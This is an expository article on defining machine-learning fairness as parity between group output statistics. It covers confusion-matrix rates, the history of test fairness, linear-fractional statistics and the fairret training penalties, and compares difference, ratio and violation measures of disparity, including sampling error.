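# Fairness as parity between output statistics: choosing the statistic for a machine-learning benchmark

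## Classifiers, groups and the counts behind fairness measures

Parity between output statistics is one way to define fairness in machine learning. Under such a definition, a model is fair if a simple statistic of its outputs, such as the share of applicants who receive a loan, has the same value in every demographic group, exactly or within a stated tolerance. Researchers apply these definitions mostly to models that help people make decisions about other people, such as whom a bank lends to, whom an employer interviews, or which defendants a court considers likely to reoffend. Almost every statistic in use is calculated from four counts per group, and anyone who has the decisions, outcomes and group memberships can work out these counts.

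### The classifier and its outputs

Most research on fairness in machine learning concerns binary classification, as Defrance, Buyl and De Bie note in *ABCFair* (2024). A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes using a description of each case, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and work history. Developers fit it to training data, which are past cases whose true labels they already know. For a loan, the true label is positive if the applicant repaid and negative if the applicant defaulted. The developers then run the classifier on a test set of cases that they held back from training, and compare its outputs with the true labels. "True" means only that the label is the one in the records. If a bank recorded a default by mistake, or a teacher's prejudice lowered a pupil's grade, the error affects the label and every count that depends on it.

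Few classifiers produce a bare yes or no. Logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks typically compute a number that ranks cases by how likely they are to be positive, as the textbook chapter *ROC Curves and AUC* explains. On a scale from 0 to 1, this number is the soft score. To turn it into a hard decision, the user picks a threshold *t* and says yes to everyone whose score *R* exceeds it:

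decision = 1 if *R* > *t*, and 0 otherwise.

A threshold of 0.5 is common but not mathematically required. Lowering the threshold gives more people a yes, both qualified and unqualified. Instead of using a threshold, some methods decide at random, so that a person with a score of 0.7 gets a yes with probability 0.7.

Which output to check for fairness depends on how the classifier is used. When software approves loans automatically, the hard decision determines whether an applicant gets the loan. When an official reads the score and then decides, Defrance and colleagues argue that the soft score may be the better output to check. They expect officials to be involved in this way especially when a decision seriously affects someone's life.

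### Base rates and the confusion matrix

A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as sex, race or age, that researchers use to group people when checking for unfairness. It may divide people into two groups or many. Combining several attributes gives finer groups, such as Black women, but each group has fewer people, so its statistics are noisier.

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Base rates often differ between groups, and most of the hard problems in this subject arise when they do.

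The decision and the true label can combine in four ways. A qualified applicant who gets a yes is a true positive, and a qualified applicant who gets a no is a false negative. An unqualified applicant who gets a yes is a false positive, and an unqualified applicant who gets a no is a true negative. The confusion matrix is the table that counts the applicants in each category.

Suppose a model screens applicants from two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 20 are, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. The model makes the following decisions.

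| Group A | Positive decision | Negative decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Not qualified | 10 (false positives) | 40 (true negatives) | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

| Group B | Positive decision | Negative decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Not qualified | 16 (false positives) | 64 (true negatives) | 80 |
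| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Whether this model counts as fair depends on which statistic we compute from the two tables. Some statistics are the same for A and B, and others differ widely.

The same cells also give the model's accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. It equals true positives plus true negatives, divided by the total number of people, which here is (40 + 40 + 16 + 64) / 200, or 80%. Accuracy is easy to misread when one label is rare. A rule that turned down all 100 applicants in group B would be right 80 times, as often as the model is in that group, but it would never find a qualified person.

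Soft scores are usually evaluated with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on a single threshold. To draw the curve, one lowers the threshold from 1 to 0 and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each setting. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people who get a yes, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative people who get one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates (course notes from EPFL, a Swiss technical university). The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half. Random guessing therefore gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

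Accuracy depends on the chosen threshold, while AUROC does not. For example, suppose two qualified applicants have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two unqualified ones have 0.6 and 0.2. The qualified applicant has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one qualified and one unqualified applicant, so AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy is 50% at a threshold of 0.5 and 75% at a threshold of 0.3.

### Benchmarks, and where mitigation methods act

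A fairness benchmark is a fixed set of datasets, tasks and measures for comparing bias mitigation methods, which change the data, the training or the outputs to bring a model closer to parity. It reports performance alongside disparity between groups, because a method can usually improve one by making the other worse.

The standard datasets are tables with one row per person. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three that are common throughout the field. Adult has 48,842 records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Compas covers 6,172 criminal defendants, with "no recidivism" as the favourable label, and Credit covers 30,000 customers, with "no default" as the favourable label. The sensitive attributes are sex and race in Adult and Compas, and sex and age in Credit. Benchmarks for other kinds of data follow the same plan. For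 example, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports accuracy and two parity measures for fourteen methods on photographs of faces.

The make-up of the test set matters a good deal, since every count comes from it. Li and colleagues noticed that earlier studies of mitigation with large language models had reported good results on test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. Balancing a test set this way removes the difference in base rates between groups. They found that balance alone improved the fairness results of the language-model methods by 36.2% or more compared with realistic, unbalanced sets. On realistic data, conventional methods beat the language-model ones on both fairness and accuracy. Most of those runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, but the ranking held with stronger models.

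Mitigation methods fall into three types according to the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training. A developer might give some people's records more weight, sample more from one group, alter labels, or remove from the features any information that reveals the sensitive attribute. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding to the loss function a penalty that grows with the disparity between groups. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

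The stage at which a method is applied determines who can use it. An outside firm without access to the data cannot pre-process it. Post-processing with separate thresholds requires knowing every applicant's sensitive attribute when the decision is made, which Defrance and colleagues observe is often infeasible.

The literature disagrees on which stage works best. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, credits in-processing with the best balance between fairness and performance, because training pursues both at once, and warns that post-processing often harms other properties of a model. But Defrance and colleagues cite a result by André Cruz and Moritz Hardt that favors post-processing. If the starting classifier is already as good as possible, setting a separate threshold for each group does at least as well as any method that acts earlier. Cruz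 and Hardt also found this in experiments with most such classifiers. Their result is better supported than Ferrara's claim, but it helps only users who can lawfully and practically apply different thresholds to different groups.

### From test fairness to machine learning

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the main fairness statistics to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when the public began to ask whether admission and hiring tests discriminated in ways the Act forbade.

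Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. The definition uses one line, fitted to all students, that predicts college grades from test scores. The test is biased with respect to a group if the line's predictions for that group are consistently too high or too low. Cleary tried this on the Scholastic Aptitude Test at three integrated colleges. Two showed no significant difference between Black and white students. At the third, the scores predicted better grades for Black students than they earned, so the test erred slightly in their favour. In the same year Robert Guion, who studied employment, wrote that discrimination is unfair when people with equal chances of success on the job have unequal chances of being hired.

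In 1971, Robert Thorndike shifted the discussion from the test itself to how it is used. He wanted each group's selection rate (the share of the group that receives a positive decision) to be proportional to the share of the group that would succeed. If half of one group and 80% of another could do the work, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. In a 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, *Bias in Selection*, Cole then proposed the rule that matters most for later work. Applicants who would succeed if selected should have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. In confusion matrix terms, the groups should have equal true positive rates.

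Cole also applied the rival rules to the same hypothetical applicants and found that they admitted very different shares of the minority group. In one of her cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The test predicts performance by the same line in both groups, but about 31% of the minority and 50% of the majority would succeed. Selection by predicted performance, which follows from Cleary's definition, admits 4.5% of the minority applicants, Thorndike's rule admits 13.3%, and Cole's own admits 16.4%. She defended her rule by arguing that prediction-based selection serves the institution, and that when a test predicts poorly for some group, capable members of that group lose places through no fault of their own.

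In 1973 Robert Linn described equality between groups in another statistic, precision, which is the share of a group's positive decisions that are correct. He did not recommend equal precision as a standard. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal true positive rates together with equal true negative rates, which means that false negative and false positive rates are also equal.

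Work then nearly stopped. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the definitions competed, some were incompatible with one another, and nobody had a principled way to choose among them. Several researchers had concluded that each formula involved a value judgment that statistics could not settle. Looking back in 2001, Cole wrote, "There were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness."

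Computer scientists took up the problem about a decade later. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) discussed statistical parity, now more often called demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. They judged it inadequate alone because a model can meet it and still treat individuals in blatantly unfair ways. They proposed treating similar individuals similarly, which requires a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand. They conceded that justifying such a measure was among the hardest parts of the proposal.

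Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, avoided the need for one by using the true label instead. Their equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, as Cole's rule did, and their equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Their main argument is also close to Cole's. They argue that the burden of poor prediction should fall on the decision maker, who can do something about it, rather than on the group for which the model works badly. In the same year, a public dispute broke out over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, describe the wider debate as still unresolved.

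Hardt and colleagues call their criteria oblivious because they depend only on the joint distribution of output, true label and group. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, eight numbers describe that distribution completely. The two tables above contain all eight, so they are enough to check any criterion of this kind. The testing researchers left open which statistic should be equal and what one can conclude when it is, so a user who defines fairness as an equal statistic still has to settle both questions.

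## Fairness as an equal statistic across groups

In *FAIRRET*, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) formalize the definition of fairness as an equal statistic across groups in a way that covers most of the statistics in the literature. They also built fairret, a software package for training neural networks to satisfy this definition. Defrance and colleagues reuse the definition in *ABCFair*, describing it as "parity between simple statistics computed over the output".

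### The definition

Let *f*(X) be the model's decision about a person with features X, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let Y be the true label. For each group *k*, let Sₖ be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. A statistic γ yields one number for each group, γ(*k*; *f*), and one for the whole population, γ(all; *f*). The model is fair with respect to γ if

γ(*k*; *f*) = γ(all; *f*) for every group *k*.

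Demographic parity is the simplest case. Its statistic is

γ(*k*; *f*) = E[Sₖ *f*(X)] / E[Sₖ],

where E is the average over the population. The product Sₖ *f*(X) equals 1 only for a member of group *k* who gets a yes. The numerator is therefore the share of the population that is in the group and gets a yes, the denominator is the share that is in the group, and their ratio is the group's selection rate. In the loan example, group A has (50/200) / (100/200), or 50%, and group B has 32%. The overall rate is 82/200, or 41%. Neither group matches it, so the model fails.

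Most surveys compare the groups with one another instead of with the whole. Buyl and colleagues prove that the two comparisons are equivalent when everyone belongs to exactly one group. Suppose the statistic equals *c* in every group. Then each group's numerator is *c* times its denominator, so the sum of the numerators is *c* times the sum of the denominators, and the overall value is also *c*.

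Comparing with the whole is useful when a sensitive attribute is a number, such as age, and there is no second group to compare with. One can replace Sₖ with the number itself, but the resulting test is weaker because it detects only linear effects. A model that favoured the middle-aged over both the young and the old could pass it.

The same formula handles several attributes at once but checks each one separately. Suppose there are two sensitive traits and four people. The person with both traits and the person with neither each score 0.7, while the person with only the first trait and the person with only the second each score 0.3. The average score is 0.5 for each trait and 0.5 overall, so parity holds even though people with exactly one trait score lower than the others. To detect this gap, the user has to treat each combination of traits as a separate group.

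The definition doesn't specify how to compare the groups when their values differ. In *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025) observe that many published fairness metrics consist of a statistic for each group and a rule for comparing the results, usually the largest difference between any two groups. Separating the statistic from the rule lets them extend the idea beyond yes-or-no decisions. For a model that predicts a quantity, for example, the statistic can be each group's mean squared error.

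### Linear-fractional statistics

The selection rate is a ratio of two averages, and so are the other common statistics. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, showed that they share what is called a linear-fractional form, meaning that the model's output enters both the numerator and the denominator linearly. Buyl and colleagues use a simpler version:

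γ(*k*; *f*) = E[Sₖ(α₀ + *f*(X)β₀)] / E[Sₖ(α₁ + *f*(X)β₁)].

The four functions α₀, β₀, α₁ and β₁ determine the statistic. They may depend on a person's features and true label, but not on the group or the model. Buyl and colleagues list eight notions of fairness.

| Notion | What must be equal across groups | α₀ | β₀ | α₁ | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
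| Conditional demographic parity | Selection rate among people with a given feature | 0 | ζ(X) | ζ(X) | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 0 | Y | Y | 0 |
| False positive parity | False positive rate | 0 | 1 − Y | 1 − Y | 0 |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 0 | Y | 0 | 1 |
| False omission parity | False omission rate | Y | −Y | 1 | −1 |
| Accuracy equality | Accuracy | 1 − Y | 2Y − 1 | 1 | 0 |
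| Treatment equality | False negatives per false positive | Y | −Y | 0 | 1 − Y |

In the second row, ζ(X) is 1 for people with a feature that the user may legitimately take into account, such as a driving licence for a driver's job, and 0 for others. The false omission rate is the share of a group's negative decisions that are wrong. In its row, the numerator averages Y − *f*(X)Y, which is 1 only for a qualified person who receives a negative decision, and the denominator averages 1 − *f*(X), which is 1 for anyone who receives one.

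Equalized odds has no row because it consists of two conditions, equal opportunity and false positive parity. Users can also add rows. ABCFair includes the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate and has the same form, with α₀ = 0, β₀ = 2Y, α₁ = Y and β₁ = 1.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different statistics, so it is safer to check the formula. Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, call false omission parity "predictive equality", while Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use that name for equal false positive rates.

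### The loan example under seven statistics

Leaving aside conditional demographic parity, which needs a feature that the example lacks, the two confusion matrices give these values.

| Statistic | Group A | Group B | Parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% | No |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% | Yes |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% | Yes |
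| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% | No |
| False omission rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 = 5.9% | No |
| Accuracy | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% | Yes |
| False negatives per false positive | 10/10 = 1 | 4/16 = 0.25 | No |

The same decisions are fair by three of the statistics and unfair by four. A user who wanted equal opportunity, or even equalized odds, would accept this model, but a user who wanted demographic parity or predictive parity would reject it.

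The split arises because the groups have different base rates. Jiang and Dobriban write each statistic in terms of a group's base rate π, its true positive rate (TPR) and its false positive rate (FPR). The selection rate is π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, and precision is π·TPR divided by the selection rate. Here TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.2 in both groups, so only π differs. With π = 0.5, precision is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. With π = 0.2, it is 0.16/0.32, or 50%. Accuracy is equal only because this model happens to classify 80% of qualified applicants and 80% of unqualified applicants correctly, so the mix of the two doesn't affect it.

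### Why some statistics are easier to enforce

In fairret's table, β₁ is 0 for five of the eight fairness notions, which means the denominators of their statistics do not contain the model's output. These statistics are called linear. The other three, which are precision, the false omission rate and the ratio of false negatives to false positives, are not.

The difference comes from the denominators. Defrance and De Bie sort the notions by the direction in which their statistics are read from the confusion matrix. The true and false positive rates divide a cell by its row total, which the data fix. Group B, for example, has 20 qualified applicants whatever the model does. The selection rate and accuracy divide by the size of the group, which is also fixed. Precision and the false omission rate divide by a column total, which depends on the model because it is the number of people who got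 a yes or the number who got a no.

For a linear statistic, the set of fair classifiers is convex once we allow random decisions, so if two classifiers are fair, choosing between them by coin toss is also fair. If one has a true positive rate of 60% in both groups and the other has 80% in both, the coin toss gives 70% in both. Convexity matters because standard algorithms can reliably find the most accurate member of a convex set, provided the loss is convex too.

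Precision lacks this property. Suppose one classifier approves 10 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants in group A, and 16 of each in group B. Its precision is 50% in both groups. A second classifier approves 40 applicants in A and 8 in B, all of them qualified, so its precision is 100% in both. Both classifiers are fair by predictive parity. If we toss a coin between them, the expected precision is 50/60, or 83%, in A and 24/40, or 60%, in B, so the combined classifier is unfair by the same criterion.

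The trouble arose because the two classifiers had different precision. Had both had 50%, any mixture of them would have had 50% as well. This is why fixing the common value in advance restores linearity. If we require γ(*k*; *f*) = *c* for a particular number *c*, we can multiply both sides by the denominator and collect terms:

E[Sₖ(α₀ − *c*α₁ + *f*(X)(β₀ − *c*β₁))] = 0.

Since *c* is now a constant, the condition is linear in *f*. For precision, it becomes E[Sₖ *f*(X)(Y − *c*)] = 0. With *c* = 0.8, each true positive adds 0.2 and each false positive subtracts 0.8, so a group needs four true positives for every false positive. Group A satisfies this, since 40 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.8 = 0, but group B does not, since 16 × 0.2 − 16 × 0.8 = −9.6.

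However, somebody has to choose *c*, and a poor choice excludes better classifiers that are also fair. Celis and colleagues instead search across the possible values. They call a model fair enough if the smallest group value is at least a fraction τ of the largest. They split the possible values into overlapping intervals, find the most accurate classifier whose group values all lie inside each interval, and keep the best of these classifiers. With τ = 0.8 and steps of 0.01, this means solving 80 problems. They prove that, given the true distribution of the data, the result is at least as accurate as the best classifier that meets the requirement exactly, and misses the requirement by no more than the step size.

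Jiang and Dobriban also search over the common value, but they work directly with each group's true and false positive rates, so each step requires solving a small linear program. Buyl and colleagues set *c* to the current model's overall value instead of searching for it, and update it during training. This takes less computation, but they have no proof that it converges.

### Turning the definition into a training penalty

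A neural network raises two further difficulties. First, its outputs are not convex in its weights, so even a linear constraint on the outputs leaves a hard optimization problem. Second, a threshold turns each score into a decision, and the decision jumps at that threshold. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this jump makes a constraint such as demographic parity neither convex nor differentiable. Training follows gradients, and the gradient of a threshold is zero almost everywhere.

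Fairret avoids the jump by computing the statistics from soft scores. If *h*(X) is the score, and the system accepts people with probability *h*(X), then a group's average score is its expected selection rate. If the user later applies a threshold, the average score only approximates the selection rate. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of another group scores 0.9 and the other half 0.3, the averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of the first group and half of the second. Steeper functions can approximate a threshold more closely, but their gradients are weaker.

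Instead of imposing fairness as a strict constraint, fairret adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × unfairness penalty.

A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. All the penalties in the package are zero exactly when the model is fair on the chosen statistic.

One family of penalties is based on each group's violation, the distance of γ(*k*; *h*)/γ(all; *h*) from 1. The package can use as the penalty either the norm of the vector of violations or SmoothMax, a smooth approximation of the largest violation. For demographic parity, such a penalty moves all scores in a group up or down by about the same amount, largely regardless of individual differences.

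The other family uses a projection. At each training step, the program holds the model fixed and searches for the fair set of scores closest to the model's own. It fixes *c* at the model's overall value so that the search is convex. The distance to the fair scores is the penalty. The program then holds those scores fixed and adjusts the model to bring its scores closer to them. Here the adjustment varies from person to person. In a group whose selection rate is too high, the highest scores fall most, and in one whose rate is too low, the lowest scores rise most. Finding the exact projection at every step would be slow, but Buyl and colleagues found that ten steps of the search were enough.

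Both kinds of penalty need enough people from each group in every batch of training data. In a test on census data, batches of about 1,000 gave nearly the same penalty as the full set, while much smaller batches overstated it. The main experiments used batches of 4,096.

### The fairret experiments

Buyl and colleagues tested the penalties on four datasets. Bank covers about 41,000 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank, CreditCard covers 30,000 clients of a bank in Taiwan, LawSchool covers about 65,500 law school applications, and ACSIncome covers about 196,000 people from US census data. They avoided the Adult dataset because it is old and noisy. Each dataset they used has at least two sensitive attributes, all of which the penalties covered together.

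The classifier was a network with three hidden layers, without the sensitive attributes as inputs. The team trained it separately for each combination of penalty, strength λ and one of four statistics: selection rate, true positive rate, precision, and false negatives per false positive. They compared the largest violation with AUROC on held-out data. The main text reports ten random seeds, though an appendix on the error estimates mentions five. For comparison, they ran three existing methods that try to make the output independent of a single sensitive attribute.

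On the two linear statistics, both SmoothMax and the main projection penalty cut the violation with little loss of AUROC, and the projection penalty did clearly better. The three older methods did worse, partly because they handled only one attribute while the test measured several. But fairret's penalties still did better when the team repeated the comparison with one attribute.

No method did well on predictive parity or treatment equality. SmoothMax never increased the violation, but it reduced it only modestly. The projection penalty, which did better than SmoothMax on linear statistics, worsened both fairness and AUROC in most cases, as did the older methods. Overfitting explains some of this, since SmoothMax reduced the violation much more consistently on the training data than on the test data. The changing value of *c* may also contribute, but the experiments do not isolate its effect.

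Later work has done better on precision, under easier conditions. Jiang and Dobriban adjusted a trained network's outputs to keep the gaps between groups in selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision to about 5 percentage points each, all at once. On ACSIncome, with five groups, the precision gap fell from 23 points to 7, which is within noise of the target, and accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. On COMPAS, the precision gap was 7 points before and after, and accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. Their method requires each person's group to make a decision, whereas fairret's network does not, so the results do not show that training penalties can achieve the same.

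Predictive parity is also harder to achieve on some datasets than on others. Buyl and colleagues cite a textbook remark that a closely related property "often comes for free" with ordinary training. Consistent with this, Celis and colleagues found that on Adult, without any fairness constraint, the lower of the two sexes' precision was 93% of the higher, while the lower selection rate was 33% of the higher. The 23-point gap on ACSIncome shows that ordinary training does not always produce predictive parity.

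### Individual fairness and removing the sensitive attribute

Parity compares groups, not individuals. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to the 50 applicants in group B who are least likely to repay, which would raise the group's selection rate to 50%. Dwork and colleagues call a version of this the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which someone picks unqualified members of a group so that their failures will seem to justify discrimination later. The bank would fail equal opportunity, because its true positive rate in B would drop sharply. But equal opportunity still doesn't determine which qualified applicants get the loans, so two nearly identical people can receive different decisions as long as the group rates match.

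Individual fairness, the alternative that Dwork and colleagues proposed, is a condition on pairs of people. A distance *d*(x, y) between 0 and 1 measures how different two people, x and y, are for the task. The model may use randomness in its decisions, but x's and y's chances of a yes must differ by at most *d*(x, y). *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that this constrains only how the model treats people who are similar.

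Individual fairness does not guarantee parity either. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap it permits between two groups equals the Earthmover distance between them, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group must be moved to match the make-up of the other. Suppose that in the loan example the distance is 0 between two equally qualified people and 1 between a qualified and an unqualified person. Turning group A, which is 50% qualified, into group B, which is 20% qualified, means moving 30% of its members a distance of 1. Individual fairness therefore allows selection rates to differ by up to 30 percentage points, which is the gap a perfect classifier would produce.

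Fairness through unawareness, many people's first idea of fairness, withholds the sensitive attribute from the model but does not require its outputs to be similar across groups. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this approach too permissive, because other features, such as zip codes, can reveal much of the same information. Leaving out the attribute can also cause harm. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering and a majority whose most talented go into finance. An employer who ignores group membership and recruits from finance will miss the minority's most talented students, even if selection rates are equal.

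The two requirements are compatible, however. Fairret's networks do not take the sensitive attribute as an input, and training still brought them closer to parity on the linear statistics. The penalty uses the attribute, so the developer needs it during training but not when the model makes a decision.

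## Measuring how far a model is from parity

Few models have exactly the same value of a statistic in every group, so a benchmark needs a measure of how far apart the values are. Researchers use several measures, which can rank the same models differently. The result also depends on which groups the user compares, whether they check decisions or scores, and how many people the test set contains.

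### Difference, ratio and violation

The violation that Buyl and colleagues use in their training penalties can also serve as a measure. In ABCFair, Defrance and colleagues report the largest one:

violation = the largest value, over all groups *k*, of |γ(*k*; *f*) / γ(all; *f*) − 1|.

In the loan example, the overall selection rate is 41%. Group A's rate is 1.22 times the overall rate (50/41) and group B's is 0.78 times (32/41), so the violation is 0.22. Two simpler measures, also common, are the difference between the highest and lowest group values and the ratio of the lowest to the highest. Parity means a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1.

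| Statistic | Group A | Group B | Overall | Difference | Ratio | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 41% | 18 points | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 68.3% | 30 points | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| False omission rate | 20% | 5.9% | 11.9% | 14 points | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The model is furthest from parity on precision and closest on the false omission rate when we measure by difference. It is furthest on the false omission rate when we measure by ratio or violation, because a 14-point gap is large relative to an overall rate of only 11.9%.

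Relative measures also change when one counts successes instead of errors. If 20% of group A's rejections and 5.9% of group B's are wrong, then 80% and 94.1% are right. The difference is 14 points either way, but the violation is 0.69 for the share of wrong rejections and 0.09 for the share of right ones.

Buyl and colleagues divide by the overall value so that a model can't lower its violation just by shrinking every group's statistic. If the bank halved its approvals in both groups, to 25% and 16%, the difference would fall from 18 points to 9, although applicants in B would be no better off relative to A. The violation would still be 0.22.

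However, the overall value depends on the sizes of the groups. With selection rates of 50% for A and 32% for B, the violation is 0.22 if the groups are equally large, 0.34 if A makes up 90% of applicants, and 0.48 if B does. The difference and the ratio between the two rates are the same in all three cases, so they are easier to compare between datasets.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues for ratios over differences because the same gap can matter more when rates are low. Two groups with error rates of 51% and 50% have nearly the same experience. If the rates are 2% and 1%, the difference is still one point, but one group's error rate is twice the other's.

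A new model can be closer to parity by one measure and further from it by the other. Suppose it cuts two groups' error rates from 20% and 10% to 12% and 4%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the ratio grows from 2 to 3. Researchers who track health inequality have the same problem when disease rates fall in every group. According to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, reviews in that field typically recommend reporting both absolute and relative measures, though many studies report only relative ones.

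Ratios become unreliable when rates are close to zero. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that a small shift in the underlying rates can change a ratio greatly, and its experiments exclude scenarios with a ratio above 5. Than's remedy is to replace any denominator smaller than a floor *c* with *c* itself. With a floor of 1%, error rates of 0.1% and 0.01% give a value of 0.1 instead of 10. The user has to choose *c* by deciding which rates are too small to matter.

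### Which groups to compare

Defrance and colleagues distinguish three ways to define groups. The binary format has one advantaged group and one disadvantaged group. It is simple, but if the model treats only some of the disadvantaged group badly, averaging them with the rest hides part of the problem. The intersectional format treats each combination of attributes as a separate group. The parallel format checks each attribute separately, as fairret does, and takes the largest violation.

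The earlier example with four people showed that checking each attribute separately can miss a gap between combinations. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the extreme case. Half the population is male and half is Black, and the two attributes are independent. A model selects all Black men and all white women, and nobody else. Men and women each have a selection rate of 50%, and so do Black and white people, so the parallel violation is 0. But the rate is 100% in two of the four combinations and 0% in the other two, so the intersectional violation is 1. If half of each combination is qualified, the model also satisfies equal opportunity for each attribute separately but violates it as badly as possible for the combinations.

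The intersectional violation is always at least as large as the parallel one. The selection rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women and white women, weighted by their numbers. An average can't be further from the overall rate than the furthest value it averages. The same is true of precision, with the numbers of approvals as the weights. In one ABCFair task built from US census data, an untreated model had a demographic parity violation of 0.046 in the binary format, 0.17 in the parallel format and 0.48 in the intersectional format.

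With many groups, the user also has to decide how to combine their values into one number. *Summary Measures of Health Inequality* separates simple measures, which compare two groups, from complex ones, which use all the groups and may weight them by size. The difference between the highest and lowest values is a simple measure, so it is the same whether one or five of ten groups have the lowest value.

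Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A group with 2% of the population and a selection rate 40 percentage points below the overall rate scores 0.008, while a group with half the population and a rate 5 points below scores 0.025. The weighting keeps noise in tiny groups from dominating the result. But *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) cites the objection that it may leave small groups unprotected even when the model treats them very unfairly.

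### Hard decisions and soft scores

A model can have parity in its hard decisions but not in its soft scores. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and the other half 0.1, while half of group B scores 0.6 and the other half 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 accepts half of each group, so the decisions satisfy demographic parity exactly. The average scores are 0.5 and 0.35, which is a violation of 0.18. The reverse can happen too, as in the earlier example where two groups had equal average scores but a threshold accepted all of one and half of the other.

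If the bank always uses a threshold of 0.5, the gap in scores has no effect on who gets a loan. The gap matters if the bank later raises the threshold to 0.7, which would shut out group B entirely, or if a loan officer sees the scores and trusts a 0.9 more than a 0.6. Checking for parity in decisions at one threshold therefore doesn't establish it at any other.

ABCFair measures parity on both soft scores and hard decisions, using a threshold of 0.5 for the decisions. In the census task above, the untreated model's binary violation was 0.046 on soft scores and 0.11 on hard decisions.

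### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different rates. For two groups with selection rates *p* and *q* and with *m* and *n* members, the standard error of the difference is

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* ).

In the loan example, the standard error is √(0.25/100 + 0.2176/100), or 6.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the 18-point gap, from about 5 to 31 points. The model very probably selects group A more often, but the true gap could be small or very large. With 50 people in each group, the interval would run from −1 to 37 points, and the data would be compatible with no gap.

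Statistics that use only part of each group are even less certain. Precision uses only the 50 and 32 people whom the model approved, and the interval around its 30-point gap runs from 9 to 51 points. A measured gap of zero is also uncertain. The true positive rates are 80% in both groups, but group B has only 20 qualified applicants, so the actual gap could be as large as 21 points in either direction.

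Sampling error also makes disparities look larger on average than they are. Suppose a model's true selection rate is 41% in each of two groups of 100 people. The measured rates will usually differ by chance, and because the measured gap can't be negative, these errors don't cancel out across samples. The average measured gap would be between 5 and 6 points, although the true gap is zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this effect in six measures of disparity, including the difference and ratio between the highest and lowest groups. They proved that some of these measures overstate the true disparity, and all six did so in simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups. The error grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people. A model could therefore seem more unfair by language than by age just because the data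 contain more languages than age bands.

The measured variance of a statistic across groups exceeds the true variance, on average, by the average squared standard error of the group values. Researchers can estimate this excess and subtract it. To get a confidence interval, they often use the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the test set. Lum and colleagues found that resampling adds further noise, which needs its own correction. When they simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 runs. With both corrections, more than 99% of the intervals contained it.

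The correction can change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on Adult and compared true positive rates by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both attributes, which would normally count as clear evidence of a disparity, but the corrected intervals included zero.

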